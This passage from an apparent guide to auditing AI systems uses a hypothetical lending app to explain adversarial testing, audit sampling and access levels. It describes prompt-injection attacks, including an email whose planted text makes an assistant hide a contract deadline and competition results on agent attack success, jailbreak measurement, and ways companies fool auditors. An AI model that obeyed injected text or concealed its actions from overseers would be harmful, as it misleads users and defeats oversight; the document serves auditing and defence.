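| Attacker | A rejected applicant who has the app's explanation, may reapply twice and has no access to the model | An applicant who can upload a document but does not know the language model's instructions |
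| Failure criterion | Automatic approval on false figures | The summary omits a missed payment, and does so more often when the hostile text is present |
| Evidence | True and false versions of each application, verification results, scores and decisions | The document with and without the text, all summaries, the model version and settings, the number of trials |

For the first test, the auditor takes 200 applications that the app rejected based on true figures. She overstates the income in 100 of them and understates the recurring expenses in the other 100, each time by enough to cross the approval threshold. This time the changed figures have to go through the app's verification step, because a real applicant's figures would.

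Suppose verification stops 97 of the false incomes but only 35 of the false expenses, and the app approves the rest. The model correctly scored the figures it received, and it would pass a consistency check on income or expenses. The weakness is in how SmartLoan verifies expenses, so retraining the model would not help.

A lender with a written scorecard could have the same weakness. SmartLoan-App's explanations make it worse, because they state how large a misstatement has to be. An applicant with many attempts could also find by trial and error that a seemingly unimportant field changes the score, so the threat model limits how often he may reapply. An applicant who actually pays off a debt to qualify is not an attacker, and the objective excludes her because it refers to true figures.

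For the second test, the auditor uses a bank statement that shows two missed payments. She submits it 50 times as it is and 50 times with added text that tries to influence the summary. Suppose the summary omits a missed payment once in the first 50 runs and 11 times in the second 50. If the text had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups. The single omission in the first 50 runs is an ordinary error, and without those runs the auditor could not estimate how many of the 11 omissions were ordinary errors too.

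Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible outcomes, which the document test could produce as follows:

| Outcome | Result of the document test |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The text repeatedly causes omissions, as in the figures above |
| Conditional penetration | It causes omissions only in some configurations, for instance when staff choose a short summary |
| Behavioural susceptibility | It makes the summary sound more favourable, but every missed payment is still there |
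| Model failure without an attack | Omissions are just as common without the text |
| No observed penetration | None of the texts the auditor tried caused omissions |

### What large competitions found

Much of the public evidence on attacks against AI agents comes from competitions that pay participants to find weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents' tools were simulated, and participants did not know which company's model they were attacking. An automated judge decided most cases, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute could review appeals.

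*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform that included only indirect injections. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. In one scenario, a marketing email contains text meant to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. If the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary of her inbox and misses the deadline.

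| | Spring 2025 competition | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Kinds of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

In the 2025 competition, every model broke its rules repeatedly, and participants achieved every type of violation they were asked to provoke. Direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7 per cent, and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2 per cent for direct attacks and 36.8 per cent for indirect ones. An auditor who tests an agent only through its chat window would therefore miss the attacks that succeed more often. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

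In the 2026 publication, excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers showed little sign of running out of ways to succeed. Some of this growth came from participants reusing a method that had already worked.

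The rates do not describe what happens to customers. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers the whole preceding conversation and the exact action to aim for, which real outsiders seldom have. But attackers had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Companies whose models took part helped to design the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, but the models were anonymous, so participants had little chance to favour one vendor.

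### When success rates can be compared

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time in the first competition and at most 8.5 per cent in the second. The second competition used different models and scenarios, and usually required the attacker to hide the result, so the lower rate does not mean that agents had become three times as safe.

The two competitions' success rates were also calculated differently. The second competition's rates divide successes by attempts. The same calculation for the first gives 3.4 per cent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall average of 12.7 per cent. It defines its rate by user session, and a session can presumably contain several attempts.

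In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such mismatches undermine many published claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

One of their examples breaks the first condition. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method of getting a model to comply with harmful requests worked 89 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for an established method. But they gave their own method 392 answers per request, from which a scoring model selected the most promising one, and the established method only one answer. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

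$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods reached 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks may come from repeated attempts.

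The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on different systems. Take two systems that attackers can really manipulate in half of all attempts. On the first, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, these figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems, but the measured success rates differ:

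$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46 \qquad 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

A poor failure criterion causes a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a study had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate would be 100 per cent, even though perhaps only one answer was a real violation.

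Testing two models with the same attacks makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, which worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This put the older model at a disadvantage, because the set included attacks that had already worked on it, while Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the competition. The set contained at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again, excluding them would lower that model's rate only to about 36 per cent, so most of the gap would remain.

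An auditor is more likely to compare one system before and after a repair. To check SmartLoan's repair of its document summaries, she should use the same attacks, number of tries and judge. She should also add new attacks, since SmartLoan may have blocked only the wording she reported.

### Skill, time and access

Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that produces no rates. Testers often use it to show that a failure is possible, and one well-documented example can be enough for that. If hostile text makes SmartLoan's language model omit missed payments, the weakness exists, however unskilled the tester was. The tester still has to repeat the attack, because one success may be an accident. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work every time.

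A tester may find nothing because the system is robust or because she did not search well enough. The 2026 competition shows how much can depend on one person. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all the attacks that used it came from a single participant. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed it. Three of the other templates also came from one participant each.

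Auditors also need enough time to make many attempts. If their attempts were independent and had the same 0.5 per cent success rate as those against Claude Opus 4.5, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that 100 attempts would all fail.

The choice of attacks can determine the result in advance. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of those that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had failed on all the closed commercial models. An auditor who tried only these on one of those models would probably report a clean result and learn almost nothing from it. She could instead ask the organisers to run their full set, which they offer to do.

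After surveying industry cases and research, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe red teaming as a valuable "big-tent idea" but warn that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that a red team examined its model without saying whether that meant two employees for an afternoon or fifty specialists for a month. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises. The workflow by Allahbakhsh and colleagues also addresses part of the criticism, because it requires testers to state the attacker, the objective and the number of trials. Neither the questions nor the workflow makes testers more skilled, so an auditor should also report who did the testing, how long they had and what they could access.

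### Adversarial testing as part of an audit

The idea of including these tests in an audit predates today's language models. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out before it launches an AI system. The auditors first analyse how the system could fail, then test it with inputs meant to provoke those failures, including very unlikely but severe ones. In one hypothetical example, a photo booth takes a picture when its software detects a smile, and the auditors look for people whose smiles it misses.

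Adversarial testing, as Raji and colleagues describe it, does not require a hostile attacker. If the booth ignores a customer's smile, an auditor should report the failure, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not call it penetration. The broader approach is more useful for SmartLoan's fairness criterion, because the app can treat an applicant unfairly even if nobody has attacked it.

Their framework also estimates a failure's likelihood from its occurrence during adversarial testing. This step is doubtful, since testers who search for failures will find them more often than ordinary users encounter them. The framework benefits from internal auditors' access to training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely see. But these auditors share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that such audits could turn into reputation management.

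An outside auditor can also examine how the company does its own adversarial testing. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, recommends a separate policy that states what the tests involve, who performs them and at what point in development. The auditor should then check that someone reviewed the results, fixed the problems and documented the changes. This is an ordinary test of a control, and she can perform it without attacking the system herself. It would show whether SmartLoan follows up on the failures its testers find, but not whether the testers are competent.

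Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models that can serve many purposes. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate such risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

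The duty falls on the company that provides the model. If SmartLoan's document summaries run on such a model, the vendor must have tested it for systemic risks, but those tests need not cover missed payments on a bank statement. The vendor doesn't know SmartLoan's instructions to the model, what its applicants can upload or how its staff use the summaries, so SmartLoan and its auditor still have to test these.

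## How many tests are enough, and what a clean result shows

An auditor who finds no failures in a test still wants to draw a conclusion about the cases she didn't test. Financial auditors do this when they check sixty payments out of several thousand. Audit sampling lets them calculate how high the overall failure rate could still be when the sample contains no failures. The calculation is short, but tests of AI systems seldom meet its conditions.

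### How auditors sample

Suppose an official at the agency has to compare each payment above EUR 10,000 with the supplier's contract and sign a form. No software enforces this, so he may sometimes forget. The agency made 4,000 such payments last year. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, the auditor has to settle four things:

- **Population:** the full set of items she wants to draw a conclusion about, here all 4,000 payments. It has to suit the question, since a sample of recorded payments cannot reveal payments that nobody recorded.
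- **Tolerable rate:** the highest share of missing forms at which she would still rely on the control as planned. This might be 5 per cent or less if she wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10 per cent or more if she also has other evidence.
- **Accepted risk:** the chance she will take of trusting a control that fails too often. A risk of 5 per cent corresponds to 95 per cent confidence.
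- **Selection:** every payment must have a chance of ending up in the sample, ideally from the whole year. Drawing at random achieves this.

If an auditor tests 60 payments and finds no missing forms, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate of missing forms above 5 per cent is acceptably low. If she finds two missing, she may conclude that the risk is too high. Population size barely affects the number of tests needed unless the population is very small, so 60 payments would also be enough for a population of four million.

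For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover asked six large accounting firms about their sampling rules. The answers imply samples of 22 to 59 items for tests of controls, and the firms typically plan to find no deviations. A sample of 22 corresponds to a tolerable deviation rate of 10 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and a sample of 59 to a rate of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

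### The failure rate a clean sample leaves open

As with repeated runs of one prompt, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the share of all cases that fail. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

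The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a certain complication cannot rule out a complication rate of one in twenty.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million decisions at that rate |
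|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 451,000 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence needs 2,995 clean tests. Few chatbot audits have people check that many answers.

The usual sample of 60 is also based on a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent, which suits controls better than decisions. The PCAOB notes that a deviation from a control need not produce an error in the accounts. If the official forgets a form, the payment is usually still correct, so the agency can tolerate some missing forms. But when SmartLoan-App wrongly rejects an applicant, the error itself harms the applicant, so a rate of 5 per cent may be far too high.

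The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule as pessimistic and warns against using it to compare risks. If an auditor tests one chatbot 60 times and another 300 times and finds no failures in either, the bounds are 4.9 and 1.0 per cent, and they differ only because she tested the second one more.

A single failure in 60 tests raises the bound from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent despite one failure, the auditor would have had to plan 93 tests.

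### When five to ten are enough

Compact suggests examining about five to ten data-handling operations to check encryption and masking at SmartLoan. If these were a random sample, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 per cent after ten clean operations, or 45.1 per cent after five.

A small number of tests can still be enough if the auditor has other grounds for generalising. Suppose one routine encrypts every record on its way into the database. If she tests one record and has good evidence that nobody changed or bypassed the routine, she has covered the rest. The firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues also use sampling less often for automated controls. She should choose which operations to test by the route the data take, with at least one for the database, one for the nightly backup and one for the file that goes to the data provider, because ten random operations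 might all go to the database.

A few tests are also enough if SmartLoan has only ten such operations and she examines all of them, or if she only wants to understand how the process works. They are not enough for the app's credit decisions. Although the model also runs the same way for every applicant, a sensible score for a salaried teacher is little evidence that a freelancer's score will be sensible.

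### Tests that nobody drew at random

In the example at the start, an auditor resubmitted 200 old applications to SmartLoan-App, added 100 that she wrote herself, and found nothing wrong. The formula gives a bound of 1.5 per cent for the 200 old applications, provided that she picked them at random and had a sound way to recognise a wrong decision. Including the other 100 would lower the bound to 1.0 per cent, but they did not come from SmartLoan's customers and may be tidier than the applications customers send.

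Tests of language models often consist entirely of prompts written for the test. The formula gives no bound on the failure rate in use from such prompts, no matter how many there are. But the company's chatbot keeps a log, so the auditor can draw 300 real questions from last month's conversations. If all 300 answers are right, the bound of 1.0 per cent applies to that month's questions.

Even with a random sample of logs, the result depends on how accurately the answers are marked. Marking errors are a form of what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce. If a grading model catches only 75 per cent of wrong answers and flags none in a sample of 300, the upper limit is 1.0 per cent for the rate of errors it can detect and about 1.3 per cent for the rate of all errors.

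### Ten versions of the same question

Suppose the auditor writes 30 questions for the chatbot and rewords each one ten ways. The chatbot will probably get all ten versions of the question about the cancellation deadline right or all ten wrong, depending on whether it has the correct deadline. If the ten versions of every question always give the same result, her 300 tests provide only as much information as 30. The bound would then be 9.5 per cent instead of 1.0, even if she had drawn the 30 questions at random.

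Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the effect on a test score. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error then indicates how far the measured score typically lies from the score on the whole set. For related questions, he uses a clustered standard error, which for a large test is approximately:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2}$$

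Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $D_g$ is the sum of the differences between each score in group $g$ and the overall average score. If the model tends to get a group's questions all right or all wrong, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. With one question in each group, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models both as if every question were independent and allowing for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when related questions were taken into account. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Precision grows with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000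 independent ones.

Running each question many times does not make up for having too few questions. Repeats average out the randomness in the answers, but not the chance involved in which questions the auditor chose. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance in the average score.

His formula does not help when every answer is right, because no score differs from the average and both standard errors are zero. The cautious solution is to count each group of related prompts as one test and use the number of groups in the formula for the upper bound.

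*evalci* (2026) presents a software library for calculating clustered errors and paired comparisons from a table of individual test items, and describes every routine as decades old. An auditor can therefore reasonably ask a vendor for scores with clustered errors, the number of groups and the number of questions.

### An open-ended population that changes

SmartLoan can list every application it received last year, and each has the same fields. Customers can type anything into a chatbot, so its log contains only what they have typed so far. If the log has no questions in Portuguese about a cancelled joint account, no sample from it can show how the chatbot would answer one. The auditor can limit her conclusion to the kinds of question in the log, and test new kinds separately before the company lets the chatbot answer them.

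Even if customers keep asking the same kinds of question, the proportion of each kind can change. Suppose SmartLoan-App decides 0.2 per cent of salaried borrowers' applications wrongly and 4 per cent of freelancers'. If freelancers send 5 per cent of applications, the overall error rate is 0.39 per cent. If a marketing campaign raises their share to 30 per cent, the rate rises to 1.34 per cent, even though the model is unchanged. An auditor who reports a separate rate for each group lets SmartLoan recalculate the overall rate when the proportions change. She needs enough tests in each group, and a random sample of 300 applications would include only about 15 from freelancers at their original share.

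### Failures found by searching

A tester who looks for failures deliberately picks a sample that does not represent the population. Suppose SmartLoan-App receives 100,000 applications a year, 500 of them from people with two mortgages. If it gets 40 per cent of those 500 wrong and all the others right, it makes 200 wrong decisions a year, an error rate of 0.2 per cent.

One auditor suspects the problem, tests 50 applicants with two mortgages and finds 20 errors. A colleague suspects that students are at risk, tests 50 of them and finds none. They measure failure rates of 40 per cent and zero for the same app, and neither is close to 0.2 per cent.

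The first auditor can still use her result if she drew the 50 cases at random from the 500. Those 500 cases make up 0.5 per cent of applications, so their errors add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate (40 per cent of 0.5). She needs a separate random sample for the other 99,500 applications. Auditors already divide populations into groups like this, and the PCAOB has them project the errors from each group separately. With a chatbot, it is hard to know how large a group is, because nobody can say what share of future messages will resemble a successful attack.

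### Stopping when the results look good

The calculation for a clean sample also assumes that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose a chatbot answers exactly 5 per cent of questions wrongly, and she will pass it only if she can show that the rate is below 5 per cent. She plans 59 tests, but extends the sample to 93 if she finds one error, to 124 after a second and to 153 after a third. If she had fixed any one of these sample sizes in advance, she would wrongly pass the chatbot at most 5 per cent of the time, but extending the sample after each error raises that to 10.6 per cent.

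Extending a sample once, under a written rule, does less harm. Two of the firms in the 2015 survey let auditors double a sample after a deviation and accept the control if they find no more. If the first sample has 60 items and auditors may double it only after finding exactly one deviation, the chance of wrongly accepting a control with a 5 per cent failure rate rises from 4.6 to 5.3 per cent.

Someone testing an AI system usually wants more freedom than this. She looks at the first twenty answers, sees that the chatbot struggles with refunds, asks more about refunds and stops when she is convinced. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a method that remains valid when the auditor works this way. It has two competing hypotheses:

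- **The model's hypothesis:** the system reaches a minimum accuracy in every group that makes up at least a set share of its use, for example 85 per cent accuracy in every group with at least 5 per cent of the questions.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set number of cases, her way of searching will lead her to groups where the system falls below that minimum.

The auditor tries to refute the model's hypothesis by betting against it. In a simple version, she starts with EUR 1 of play money. Before each test she names a group, draws a case from it at random and stakes everything she has. If the system gets the case wrong, her money doubles. If it gets the case right, she keeps about 82 per cent. When the system is right exactly 85 per cent of the time, the bet is fair:

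$$0.15 \times 2 + 0.85 \times \frac{0.70}{0.85} = 1$$

When the system is more accurate than that, she loses money on average. So if the model's hypothesis is true, she can't expect a profit, whichever groups she chooses and whenever she stops, and her chance of ever turning EUR 1 into EUR 20 is at most 1 in 20. If she reaches EUR 20, she can therefore reject the hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level. Eight errors in 20 cases would bring her to about EUR 25.

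To test her own hypothesis, the auditor makes the opposite bet, winning when the system is right. She starts this bet only after using up the set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the next case might still lead her to a weak group. If her money reaches EUR 20 in this bet, the system passes the audit.

Formally, a pass shows only that at least one group the auditor chose after the starting point met the minimum. It is evidence that no weak group exists only if her search is certain to close in on a weak group eventually, and even then the proof holds only as the number of cases grows without limit. The method also cannot estimate average accuracy, because she deliberately picks hard cases.

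Zhou and colleagues tried the method with automated auditors. In one experiment, they used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. Each audit could use at most 250 marked answers. Auditors that learned from earlier answers detected the weakness more often than those that followed a fixed plan, which often passed the flawed system. Those passes were correct for the search performed but could easily mislead a reader. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could finish in 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weak group, no method reported one.

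Another experiment used a real language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88 per cent of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 per cent. With the minimum set at 83 per cent, 11 of the 28 categories fell short. The learning auditor had no access to the system's accuracy in each category, yet it sampled the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. The most successful version of the betting method adjusted its odds to the failure rate observed so far and allowed for a slow start to the search.

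These experiments support using the method to find weak groups with few expert judgements, which are expensive. They do not show how well human auditors search, because every auditor was a program.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A chatbot that passes 1,000 tests may later answer ten million questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that larger scale from the smaller test. A single good answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give a bad one, so they estimate a failure probability for each question, either from many repeated answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. They then focus on the questions with the highest failure probabilities.

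Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ often shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one question in 100 fails at least 1 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 fails at least 5 per cent of the time. Then $-\ln Q(n)$ falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Continuing the pattern gives:

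| One question in | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Fails at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% of the time |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% of the time |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.95 | 14% of the time |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 28% of the time |

(The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test instead of using two points.)

They tested this mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with questions designed to elicit instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of test sizes, forecasts of the worst question's failure probability were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for an auditor, since a forecast of 2 per cent could mean anywhere from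 0.2 to 20 per cent. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

A failure can also be likely overall even when no single question is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 86 per cent. Testers looking for a prompt that reliably breaks the model would not find one.

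The forecasts assume that test questions and later questions come from the same source, so they do not account for changes in use, such as when an attacker adapts his questions to the model's replies or a company gives its chatbot a new task. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, well short of the billions of questions that large services receive. They suggest updating the forecast with real questions while the system is in use, but an auditor would need continuing access to the company's logs to do this.

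## Access to the system, and systems that behave differently under test

An auditor who tests SmartLoan-App assumes that the app treats her applications the same way it treats customers' applications. This assumption is false if the company gives her a different system from the one customers use, or if the model reacts to signs of a test. How likely she is to notice either problem depends partly on what the company lets her see.

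### Seven levels of access

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, distinguish seven levels, from reading about a system to seeing everything inside it. For SmartLoan they would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the auditor gets | Tests this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Information about how SmartLoan builds the app, but no use of the model | Checklists for policies and development records |
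| 2. Model | Answers to applications she writes herself | Gender pairs, hostile inputs |
| 3. Input | The applications used in training | Approval rates by group on real applications |
| 4. Outcome | The repayment records for those applications | Error rates by group, a reference model |
| 5. Parameters | Control over the model's parameters | Whether small changes to them alter many decisions |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective that training pursued | Retraining towards the same objective, trade-offs between accuracy and fairness |
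| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model | An exact rerun of the training, a review of how developers chose the model |

Koshiyama and colleagues consider level 4 typical for credit scoring. They place New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, at the same level. They think the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms need only level 1.

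A document can reveal what thousands of queries would miss, even though ranking all types of access on a single scale puts documents lowest. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) suggests that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weighting.

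### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that the ability to query the finished model is the one kind of access every audit should have. Training data, procedure and architecture don't determine how a model will behave, so only the trained model shows what the system does. Queries also reveal little about trade secrets, cost less than other kinds of access, and let an auditor reuse tests when the developers change the model's design. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, but concede that such tests don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

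In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that queries are useful but object that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. She also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a company's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, so she doesn't know what would happen if somebody removed the filter.

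An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability that the developers suppressed comes back. Sometimes she can collect evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. By querying it, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't flatter them. If she could show that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, she would have reason to expect no such flattery in conversations she hadn't tried.

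Evidence from a model's internals is still hard to get. Casper and colleagues describe the tools for reading them as imperfect, and thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Their case for white-box access is strongest for rare, severe failures. An auditor needs only queries and a log to estimate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use.

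Secrecy is a weaker objection to deeper access than companies make it sound, because the auditor doesn't have to take the model home. Casper and colleagues list three kinds of protection:

- The company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results. She can develop them first on a mock version of the model and data.
- She can work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.
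- Contracts and professional rules can bind her to confidentiality, as they already bind financial auditors.

### When the company changes its answers

One of Cen and Alur's arguments for queries is that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They contrast this with human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences when they know an auditor is watching. But the guarantee no longer holds if a company puts other software between the model and the auditor.

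Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that behaved differently in emissions tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's public Ad Library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

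A lender would have to change very little. Suppose SmartLoan-App approves 62 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, and the criteria allow a difference of 5 points. The auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the app would approve 124 and 110 of them. If SmartLoan turns four of the women's rejections into approvals, the gap falls to exactly 5 points and the app passes. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule for the minimum number of changed answers, $m$:

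$$m \geq (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

Here $d$ is the real gap in the auditor's set, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. If the auditor includes only 50 women, the fraud is easier because changing one answer is enough.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single connection to the system can't detect such changes if the company knows her queries and her measure of fairness, because the altered answers look just like those of a fair model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a company that shows a fair model during the audit, then switches to a more accurate but less fair one that gives the same answers on the audited cases. Resubmitting her 400 applications later wouldn't expose the switch, since every decision would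 be unchanged.

A company can also mislead an auditor with its explanations of decisions. The auditor can detect a false explanation by resubmitting applications with changed details, but this does not reveal whether the company left out other reasons. For example, if either a higher income or a different postcode might have reversed a decision, the company can mention only the income. Casper and colleagues also note that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

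### Catching altered answers

To detect the fraud, the auditor needs something the company doesn't know she has. She might collect decision letters from real customers and slip their applications into her set. Godinot and colleagues call such cases canaries. If SmartLoan alters $m$ of $n$ answers and there are $k$ canaries, each with a chance $q$ of going unrecognised, the probability of catching at least one alteration is

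$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

If SmartLoan alters four of 400 answers and can't recognise the auditor's fifty canaries, she has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one change. Her chance improves if she picks cases that SmartLoan would want to change. With 25 women whom the app rejected and 25 men whom it approved, it is about 74 per cent if SmartLoan changes four women's rejections to approvals, and 60 per cent if it changes four men's approvals to rejections. The letters have to come from the model version under audit, or an ordinary update could look like fraud.

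An auditor without letters can check the answers against her own labelled data set and suspect manipulation if they contain more errors than an unmanipulated model would make. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that this fails if the company knows the data set, because it can then choose answers that are both fair and plausible, so the auditor can't use public test data.

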